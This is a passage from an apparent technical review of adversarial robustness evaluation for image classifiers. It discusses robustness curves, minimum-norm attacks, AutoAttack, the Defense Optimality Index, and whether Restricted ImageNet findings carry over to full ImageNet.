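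Risse and colleagues also proved that crossings can follow any pattern. For any two disjoint finite sets of radii, some pair of classifiers exists in which the first is more robust at every radius in one set and the second is more robust at every radius in the other. Their construction puts one class on the left of a line and the other on the right, with a wide gap between them. One classifier has its boundary at the left edge of the gap, and the other has its boundary at the right edge. Each classifier's robustness curve then depends mostly on the points on the side nearest its boundary, which can be placed freely. Real networks are unlikely to behave so erratically, but the theorem shows that the order at an untested radius can't be inferred from tested radii without further assumptions.

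A curve may also show that a network is robust only up to the radius it was trained for. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, Risse and colleagues found that the curve's slope changed near the training radius of 0.1. They considered this a possible sign of overfitting, because training may have moved the decision boundary just far enough from the images to pass the test.

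### The fast adaptive boundary attack on Restricted ImageNet

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced one of the most widely used minimum-norm attacks. It treats the network as linear around the current image and uses this approximation to estimate where the nearest decision boundary lies. Each iteration has four steps:

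1. **Distance.** For each wrong class, the attack divides the gap between the logits of that class and the correct one by a norm of the gap's gradient. For ℓ∞ attacks, this norm is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If the gap is 2 and the sum is 400, the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.005. The attack picks the nearest boundary.
2. **Projection.** It finds the closest point on that approximate boundary to the current image and the closest point to the original image, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1.
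3. **Mixing.** It moves to a weighted average of the two points, slightly overshooting the boundary. The second point pulls the search towards the original image, so that the perturbation stays small.
4. **Step back.** If the network misclassifies the new image, the attack records the distance and moves a tenth of the way back to the original.

A short search along the line between the original and the best image found then reduces the distance a little further.

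Croce and Hein tested the attack on three ResNet-50 networks that Tsipras and colleagues had trained on Restricted ImageNet: one with standard training, one with ℓ∞ adversarial training and one with ℓ2 adversarial training. They used the first 500 test images and five radii per norm. The ℓ∞ results for the two robust networks, in per cent, were:

| ℓ∞ radius | ℓ∞-trained, PGD | ℓ∞-trained, boundary attack | ℓ2-trained, PGD | ℓ2-trained, boundary attack |
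|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| 4/255 | 45.4 | 47.4 | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| 6/255 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 13.2 | 15.0 |
| 8/255 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 10/255 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

At 2/255, the smallest of these radii and the closest to the usual 0.005, the ℓ∞-trained network leads by 1.6 points under PGD. That is eight images, which could easily be chance. The lead is 39 images at 4/255 and two at 10/255, so the gap between the networks is much clearer in the middle of the curve than at either end. The networks differ even more under the ℓ2 norm, where PGD at a radius of 2 leaves the ℓ2-trained network with 71.8% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one with 46.2%.

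A classifier that always answers "dog" has an accuracy of 58.1% at every radius. Both trained networks are more accurate than that at 2/255 and less accurate at 4/255. Interpolating between the PGD results suggests that the ℓ∞-trained network falls to 58.1% at about 3/255, although the share of dogs among these 500 images may differ somewhat from 58.1%.

The network with standard training fails at much smaller radii. PGD reduces its accuracy to 37.8% at half a grey level and to 1.0% at 1.25 grey levels (just under 0.005).

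PGD was usually the slightly stronger attack on Restricted ImageNet. Its ℓ∞ robust accuracies were 0.9 points lower on average than the boundary attack's, though the boundary attack was never more than 2.0 points behind the best attack. The boundary attack's curves are therefore slightly too high, but they took less time to compute. For 50 images, it needed 2,268 seconds for all five ℓ∞ radii, while PGD needed 4,738 seconds, or about 950 per radius. At these settings, a minimum-norm attack such as the boundary attack is faster when testing three or more radii. Croce and Hein noted that PGD can also be made faster, because an image that fails at one radius need not be tested again at larger radii.

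### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack, the standard attack on RobustBench, runs four attacks one after another:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and increases the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss based on a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if all logits are multiplied by a constant;
- the fast adaptive boundary attack;
- the Square attack, which uses no gradients but changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

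The two PGD versions and the Square attack search within a ball of fixed radius, so they show only whether they succeeded at that radius. The boundary attack finds a distance, but AutoAttack uses that distance only to check whether the perturbation is within the radius. Each point on the curve therefore requires a separate run.

AutoAttack takes more computation on a more robust network, because its later attacks run only on images that survived the earlier ones. Scionis and colleagues measured this computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack used 192 queries per image on a network with no robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%. Small radii should therefore take the most computation to test, since more images survive there.

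### *Adversarial Frontiers* and the Defense Optimality Index

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing single-radius leaderboards with curves over a range of radii. They tested 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The tests covered the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and ℓ0, which counts how many values change.

They began with a pool of minimum-norm attacks, some of which also ran from random starting points or towards particular wrong classes. For each image, the smallest distance that any attack finds is the best available estimate of the true minimum. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they built smaller ensembles on 17 of the models. At each step, their algorithm added the attack, or extension of an attack, that most reduced the gap between the ensemble's curve and the best available one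 per extra query. They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones.

On the 13 models left out of this process, the largest ensemble estimated the whole curve at least as well as AutoAttack for 12 models under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ comparison is less favourable to the ensemble than it sounds, because Scionis and colleagues approximated AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between ten radii. These lines lie above the true curve wherever it flattens out, which makes AutoAttack look weaker. At the reference radius, AutoAttack's ℓ∞ results were 0.2 points lower than the ensemble's on average, and the ensemble matched or beat it on only five of the 13 models. Under ℓ2, the ensemble's results were 1.5 points lower on average, so it was clearly the stronger attack.

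To rank the models, they defined a defense frontier. For each image it takes the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves, as if one could always choose the best model for that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model f compares its curve with the frontier's:

DOI(f) = area under f's curve / area under the frontier's curve

Both areas are measured from radius zero to the radius at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. In the five-image example, the frontier consists of the larger distances, which average 0.0206. Network A has an index of 0.0104/0.0206 = 0.50, and network B has an index of 0.83.

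Because the area under a curve is the average distance and the denominator is the same for every model, the index ranks models by their average distance, and the frontier only sets the scale. Scionis and colleagues named the dependence on the pool as a limitation, and fixed and released their pool so that later scores would be comparable. But adding a model can only lower the other scores by the same factor, so it can't change their order.

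A more serious objection is that the index still depends on a choice of radii. It gives equal weight to every radius up to the end of the frontier, including radii at which a perturbation may change what the picture shows. Network B has the higher index even though it is 40 points behind at a radius of 0.005, so the index would mislead a researcher who cares only about changes of one grey level.

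The index changes the order of real models. On CIFAR-10, two models have a robust accuracy of 67.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and a network by Gowal and colleagues has 66.5%. Under the index, the Gowal network is first with 87.7%, and the other two have about 83.8%.

### How much the ranks move

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack's results at each of ten radii. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five ranks across these radii. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two ranks.

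Some of these changes in rank mean little, because seven CIFAR-10 models have ℓ2 indices between 55.7% and 58.3%, and a small change in accuracy can move one of them past several others. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a robust accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 points. Many of the models were trained for the ℓ∞ norm, so the ℓ2 ranking compares them on a norm they were not trained for.

Other reversals are too large to dismiss. At the ℓ2 reference radius of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model has 71.1% robust accuracy and another, trained against three norms at once, has 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger radius, and the second model has a slightly higher index.

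Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found just one pair of models, both ImageNet models, whose order changes only beyond the reference radius. Most of the ℓ∞ rank changes therefore probably involve smaller radii. This is plausible because the models are ranked by standard accuracy at a radius of zero and by resistance to a fairly strong attack at 4/255, so the order has to change somewhere in between. The Restricted ImageNet radius of 1.275 grey levels would fall within this range, so a ranking there may partly reflect standard accuracy.

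### Attack strength as a separate source of error

A curve is only as reliable as the attack behind it, and a weak attack can make it too high at every radius.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, kept the radius fixed and varied only the query budget. They took 42 pretrained image networks, trained a new final layer for each on 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked them with PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. One vision transformer withstood ten-step PGD on 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly, but 200-step PGD on 8.4%. Another lost 2.0 points with the same increase in steps, and 17 of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points.

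The ten-step score did not predict which networks would collapse. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Huang and colleagues found a better predictor by measuring how much further ten-step PGD reduces the correct class's lead than a single step does. After they divided this difference by the reduction that a linear approximation predicts, the correlation was 0.811. This measure can save computation, since the ten-step attacks took 2.15 hours on a graphics card and the 200-step attacks took 41.03.

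Such collapses may be less common among adversarially trained networks, whose loss tends to be smoother. On the ℓ∞-trained Restricted ImageNet network, Croce and Hein measured 45.4% at 4/255 with both one run of PGD and ten. But restarts are only one way to strengthen an attack, and similar attacks may agree because they share a weakness.

Croce and Hein gave an extreme example of such a weakness. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and got these robust accuracies:

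| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD on the original network | 90.2% |
| PGD after dividing the logits by a million | 12.9% |
| The same with a larger step size | 2.5% |
| Fast adaptive boundary attack | 0.3% |

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change any predictions. But when the logits are very large, the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The boundary attack divides the gap between logits by the gradient of that gap, so the scale of the logits cancels out.

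Even careful tests can miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to design attacks specifically against them. The ensembles of Scionis and colleagues would not solve this problem, because they contain only attacks that use the network's weights and follow its gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledged that defences that hide their gradients, or have parts without gradients, may therefore score too high.

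Increasing the query budget can lower a measured curve but can't raise it, provided the larger attack includes the smaller one. Scionis and colleagues used this to reject weak models early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, further queries can't raise it. However, the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new model's curve.

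*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* defines a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 attack iterations as more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10. That is a reasonable measure of the attacker's effort, but both defences have a true robust accuracy of zero.

### One reference radius or a curve?

Testing at a single reference radius makes it easier to use the strongest attacks, because researchers can devote all the computation for each image to that radius and design an attack for a particular defence. The ℓ∞ results of Scionis and colleagues suggest that this advantage still matters, since AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the reference radius than ensembles built to estimate the whole curve.

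Including the radius used in older papers keeps new results comparable with theirs, since most of them report only one radius. It is also fairer to developers who trained for that radius. Carlini and colleagues wrote that attacks should stay within the limits stated for a defence, because success outside them doesn't disprove the claimed robustness.

These are good reasons to keep a common radius, but not to report only that one. A curve includes the common radius, and readers who care about the training radius can see how robust the model is there and whether robustness ends abruptly just beyond it. Risse and colleagues admitted that when two curves cross, someone still has to decide which radii matter. A curve lets readers decide for themselves instead of accepting the choice made in the paper that introduced the dataset.

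A curve is especially useful on Restricted ImageNet, where the reference radius has little justification and good training methods often tie. The networks that Croce and Hein tested lost almost all their robust accuracy between 2/255 and 10/255, so a curve from 0 to 10/255 would cover nearly the whole decline. An evaluation could run AutoAttack at 0.005, for comparison with earlier work, and at 4/255, where the networks differed more. A minimum-norm attack could supply the rest of the curve. The plot should also have a horizontal line at 58.1% to show where a network's robust accuracy falls below that of a classifier that always predicts "dog".

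## What Restricted ImageNet has been used to show, and whether it carries over to full ImageNet

The best-known results on Restricted ImageNet are about the features that adversarially trained networks learn from photographs. In these studies, the exact robust accuracy matters less than whether training at a small radius changes those features, and whether the same change happens with the 1,000 classes of full ImageNet.

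### Gradients that follow edges

Tsipras and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value and displayed it as an image, so that the most influential pixels stood out. The result looked like noise for networks with standard training, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for networks with adversarial training. They only scaled the gradients and clipped extreme values, while earlier researchers had needed much more elaborate methods to get recognizable pictures from standard networks.

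Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to small changes to an image. People ignore these changes too, so the network should rely on features more like the ones people use. The effect also appeared at radii much larger than the training radius, which they used to produce visible changes. At these radii, the images that fooled a robust network often looked like another class, while those that fooled a standard network still looked like noisy versions of the original.

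Their remark that small training radii were enough to make networks rely on the most robust features is probably the best argument for a radius as small as 0.005. But the evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because they judged the pictures by eye, called the gradient experiments exploratory, and mainly compared robust networks with standard ones. A small radius clearly changes the features, but testing whether a larger one changes them further would require networks trained at several radii.

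A simple model in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests that the change is gradual. Two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. Its weights, Σ⁻¹μ, are also its gradient. Against a slightly simplified ℓ2 attacker with a small enough radius, robust training still learns the correct mean but replaces Σ with

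Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ is close to zero for a tiny radius and larger for a larger one.

Suppose one input has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both means are one standard deviation from zero, so the inputs are equally informative, but an attacker can reverse the second with a change of only 0.2. The standard weights are (1, 10), at an angle of 79° to the line between the class means. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weights become (0.84, 0.73) and the angle shrinks to 35°. The gradient then points more directly from one class towards the other, which may be why people find it easier to recognize.

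### Useful features that people can't see

The same 2019 paper, by Ilyas, Tran and four of the researchers who had introduced the dataset, asked whether the fragile patterns that standard networks use really predict the label. A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. For labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

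E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ] > 0

A feature can pass this test at one radius and fail it at a larger one, so any result about non-robust features is specific to the radius used. On Restricted ImageNet, the group used an ℓ2 radius of 3, three times the 2018 value. For 224×224 photographs, the ℓ2 ball of radius 3 contains the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.005, whose corners are 1.94 from the centre.

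The main experiment created training images whose labels matched only their non-robust features:

1. Train a network on the original images in the standard way.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and perturb the image within the radius to make the network predict that class.
3. Replace the correct label with the target class. A picture that people see as a dog may now have the label "fish".
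4. Train a new network on the relabelled images, and test it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

The group chose the targets either at random or by shifting every class to the next one on the list. The new networks had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
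| Perturbed images, shifted targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The networks learned to recognize real animals from pictures that looked mislabelled to people, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. Shifting the labels is a stricter test of this than choosing them at random. With random targets, a perturbation may add a small amount of a robust feature, and Gabriel Goh found that this accounts for a little of the accuracy. With shifted targets, the visible animal is always paired with the wrong label, so a network that relies on visible features does worse on the test images.

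Training on the shifted labels would not have biased the network towards answering "dog", so the 58.1% accuracy of always giving that answer is a misleading baseline for the network's 64.4%. If the group kept the natural class sizes, the most common training label was the class after dogs, and always giving that answer would be right on at most 10.3% of the test images. Even if the network recognized every other animal, it would have to recognize 39% of the dogs to reach 64.4%.

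In a companion experiment, the group tried to keep only the robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until an adversarially trained network's internal features for the two nearly matched. Standard training on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images gave 85.4% standard accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Standard training on the original images gave 95.3% and 0%, and adversarial training on them gave 90.8% and 70.9%. The rebuilt images therefore passed on some, but not most, of the robustness. The group repeated this experiment on Restricted ImageNet.

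Neither experiment was run on the full ImageNet, because robust training there was difficult and took a lot of computation. That is a good reason to leave out the companion experiment, but the relabelling experiment needs only standard networks. Creating its images took 100 attack steps per training image, about as much computation as 100 epochs of standard training, so creating them for all 1,000 classes would have required only the equivalent of one extra training run of ordinary length.

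The experiments also don't prove that every adversarial perturbation exploits useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network, but another network trained on images with these perturbations can't learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and his co-authors accepted this and claimed only that useful non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability.

### Rebuilding an image from its features

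The same six researchers used both datasets in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, which makes it the most direct evidence on whether findings carry over. A network's representation R(x) is the list of values in its last layer before the output. The researchers started from one image, x₁, and changed it to match the representation of another, x₂:

minimize ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂ over δ

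The researchers added a perturbation δ to an image x₁ to make a network's representation of it match that of another image, x₂. With a standard ResNet-50, they could match the representation while the picture still looked like x₁, but with a robust ResNet-50, the picture came to resemble x₂. This also worked from random noise, and for photographs from ImageNet classes that Restricted ImageNet leaves out. They couldn't closely match the robust network's representation unless they allowed δ to be much larger than the training radius of 3.

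They also changed images to maximize a single value in R(x). In the robust network, maximizing the same value from different starting images produced the same kind of recognizable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs. In the standard network, the results mostly looked meaningless. Earlier work had improved such pictures by penalizing unnatural images, but that makes it hard to tell what comes from the network and what from the penalty.

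The researchers repeated the matching and single-value experiments on all 1,000 classes and described the results as nearly identical. Other experiments, such as blending two photographs by averaging their representations, used only Restricted ImageNet. The accuracies, in per cent, changed far more than the pictures did:

| Dataset | Standard training, standard accuracy | Standard training, robust accuracy | Adversarial training, standard accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
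|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 98.01 | 4.74 | 92.39 | 81.91 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 0.13 | 57.90 | 35.16 |

All four networks are ResNet-50s, and the robust accuracies are for 20-step PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 3. Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 5.6 points on the subset and by 18.2 on the full dataset. Robust accuracy is 47 points lower on the full dataset, partly because a constant answer is already 58.1% accurate on the subset. As a share of the possible gain over a constant answer, robust accuracy is 0.57 on the subset and 0.35 on the full dataset. Evidently, a result about what features look like can carry over to 1,000 classes even when the accuracy figures do not.

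### Tests on medical images and on people

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (April 2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images, using random targets and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so a common class couldn't inflate their scores as dogs can on Restricted ImageNet. Networks trained only on relabelled images reached 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

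Repeating the experiment at 8/255 raised accuracy slightly on some datasets and lowered it more on others. Accuracy stayed well above chance on all five, so the finding doesn't depend on one carefully chosen radius. Mouton and colleagues didn't try shifted targets, so traces of robust features may explain a little of the accuracy. Still, similar results on such different images make it likely that full ImageNet also contains useful non-robust features.

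They also found a practical reason to avoid such features, which is that robust networks did better on images with noise, blur and other corruptions in four of the five datasets. On the tissue slides, training with TRADES at 4/255 raised balanced accuracy on corrupted images from 24.9% to 45.8%, but lowered it on ordinary images from 88.6% to 76.1%.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) put the idea that robust networks use more human features to a harder test. Reznik and his co-authors started with four robust classifiers for the full ImageNet and created 1,008 images with BigGAN, an image generator. For each image, they adjusted the generator's inputs until two of the classifiers confidently chose different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two classes.

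The four classifiers agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images made to divide them from another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers can agree with a person on each image. A single classifier could still have stood out, but none did. In a simulation where people judged as one of the classifiers did, that classifier agreed with them over 85% of the time.

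The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to create the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers did not agree detectably more often with people.

This doesn't contradict the pictures from 2018 and 2019. Robust training constrains a network's outputs only near real photographs, and the generated images didn't have to be near any. A robust network can respond to the same edges and stripes as people but put the boundary between two classes elsewhere. But the result limits the 2018 explanation, which suggested a more general similarity to human vision. The classifiers here were trained at 4/255, about three times the usual Restricted ImageNet radius of 0.005, and there is no obvious reason why training at the smaller radius would bring them closer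 to people.

### A diffusion-model classifier at 4/255

Researchers have also used Restricted ImageNet to compare defences. In 2023 Chen, Dong and colleagues proposed turning a diffusion model into a classifier, in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. Such a model predicts the noise in a noisy image, and it should predict it best when it receives the correct class as an extra input. The classifier adds noise to the test image, measures the prediction error for each class, and converts the errors into probabilities:

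p(y | x) = exp(−error for class y) / sum of exp(−error) over all classes

Before this, it shifts each pixel value by up to 8/255 to make the image more likely under the diffusion model, which may undo part of an attack.

On 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, the classifier had 75.7% robust accuracy, 4.8 percentage points more than the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. Chen and his co-authors then tested it on 256 Restricted ImageNet images at 4/255, using a ready-made diffusion model for ImageNet. It scored 58.40%, while four adversarially trained ImageNet networks scored between 38.67% and 56.64%, and a method that uses a diffusion model only to clean the image scored 29.30%.

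To reduce 1,000 classes to nine superclasses, the researchers averaged the logits within each superclass for the existing networks, but used only the first original class in each superclass for their own classifier. This difference alone could account for a small lead.

The reported lead is 1.75 points, or four to five images. The standard error of a single score near 57% is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 256), or 3.1 points. For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 4.4 points. Testing both classifiers on the same images reduces it, because only images that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If 20% of the images are of this kind, the standard error is

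√(0.20 / 256) ≈ 0.028

The lead is well below this 2.8 points. Even in the most favourable case, where the diffusion classifier got five images right that the other got wrong and the reverse never happened, two equally good classifiers would produce such a one-sided result one time in sixteen. If the classifiers disagree on 20% of images, a lead of 1.75 points would need about 2,600 images to reach two standard errors.

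The 58.40% is also not a possible score on 256 images, since 149 correct answers give 58.20% and 150 give 58.59%. It may be the average of two runs. More importantly, always answering "dog" scores 58.1% on the full test set, so none of the six methods clearly beat a classifier that ignores the image. The attack also computed gradients as if the initial shift of the image changed nothing, which weakens the evaluation. The researchers compared this shortcut with exact gradients on CIFAR-10 and found little difference, but they had enough memory to test only one shifting step instead of five.

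### Full ImageNet in 2026

The four classifiers behind the BigGAN images show how far robust training on the full dataset has come. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives these accuracies for 1,000 ImageNet test images, with AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
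| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ViT-B/16 and Swin-L are vision transformers, and the other two are convolutional networks. All four were adversarially trained on ImageNet itself. The standard error of the highest score is about 1.5 points. In February 2025 the RobustBench leaderboard also included three classifiers built from the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L networks, and some of these may score slightly higher.

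At a radius of 4/255, Swin-L has a robust accuracy of 62.3% on 1,000 classes, compared with 58.4% for the diffusion classifier on nine superclasses. The test images differ, but merging labels can't lower a network's true robust accuracy if the network keeps its original predictions. Good robust accuracy at that radius therefore no longer requires a small subset with broad labels.

The 2018 argument about computation has weakened too. The researchers who made it trained a robust ResNet-50 on all 1,000 classes the following year, with seven PGD steps and 110 epochs. Xie and colleagues needed 128 graphics cards for their 2018 classifier, but Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) described standard settings for training on eight in *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for robust image classifiers. Their Swin-B, another vision transformer, reached 75.1% standard accuracy and 47.4% robust accuracy under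 AutoAttack at 4/255, and the trained network can be downloaded.

Restricted ImageNet may make experiments that require many networks possible. It has a fifth of ImageNet's training images, so training for the same number of epochs takes about a fifth of the computation. This saving matters when comparing three methods at five radii with five random seeds each, which requires training 75 networks. Public networks can't replace these runs. Reznik and his co-authors had only one copy of each network, and the training recipes differed, so they declined to attribute differences between the networks to architecture.

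The computational argument for using the subset therefore still holds for controlled comparisons, but few researchers who use the subset have taken advantage of it. Yang and colleagues, for instance, trained each network once, at a single radius.

### Which conclusions carry over

The findings about visible features have the best support on 1,000 classes, and those about accuracy have the worst.

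| Finding on Restricted ImageNet | Evidence on full ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Matching a robust network's representation recreates the image | Nearly identical results in the same study |
| Single values in a robust network produce recognizable patterns | Nearly identical results in the same study |
| Gradients of robust networks follow visible edges | Indirect support from the two findings above |
| Networks can learn from non-robust features alone | No test in the original study |
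| Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by only 3 to 6 points | An 18-point loss at the same ℓ2 radius of 3 |
| Images with different labels are far apart compared with the radius | No measurement in the original study |
| Adversarial training and TRADES tie at 0.005 | No test in the original study |

The distance between classes is the result most likely to change on full ImageNet. Photographs with different superclasses in Restricted ImageNet also have different labels in full ImageNet, which adds 797 classes and labels breeds such as the beagle and the basset hound separately. If the images are the same size, the smallest distance between classes can therefore only stay the same or shrink. Near-duplicate photographs with different breed labels would bring it close to zero. This makes the argument that an accurate and robust classifier must exist weaker for full ImageNet than for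 the subset.

It is harder to predict whether the tie between adversarial training and TRADES would hold on full ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, an attacker can succeed by changing the prediction from one breed to another, so the methods may differ more even at a radius of 0.005. A ranking at 0.005 on nine superclasses is poor evidence for a ranking at 4/255 on ImageNet, where the larger radius and finer labels both make the task harder.

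### Imagenette, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-100

Other reduced versions of ImageNet also save computation. They keep the original labels instead of merging them, and their classes are about equal in size.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Usual image size | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 9 | 257,748 | 10,150 | 224×224 or 64×64 | 58.1% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 9,469 | 3,925 | 224×224 | 11% |
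| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 64×64 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | about 130,000 | 5,000 | 224×224 | 1% |

Imagenette needs by far the least computation because it has only a twenty-seventh as many training images as Restricted ImageNet. It is useful for checking that code works or trying an idea quickly. But its classes, which include churches, golf balls and parachutes, were chosen to be easy to tell apart, so it shares the main weakness of broad superclasses. It also has under a thousand training images per class, so methods that prevent overfitting may score better on it than methods that would do best on ImageNet.

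Tiny ImageNet has many narrow classes, as full ImageNet does, but its images are smaller. The same ℓ∞ radius therefore allows a smaller total change than on 224×224 photographs, so results may not carry over to full-size images.

ImageNet-100 keeps the full-size photographs and original labels, and needs about half as much computation per epoch as Restricted ImageNet. It is probably the best of the four for predicting which training method will work best on ImageNet. However, researchers don't all use the same 100 classes, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the class lists match. Restricted ImageNet has a fixed class list and a longer record of experiments on features, so it is a reasonable choice for repeating or extending those experiments.
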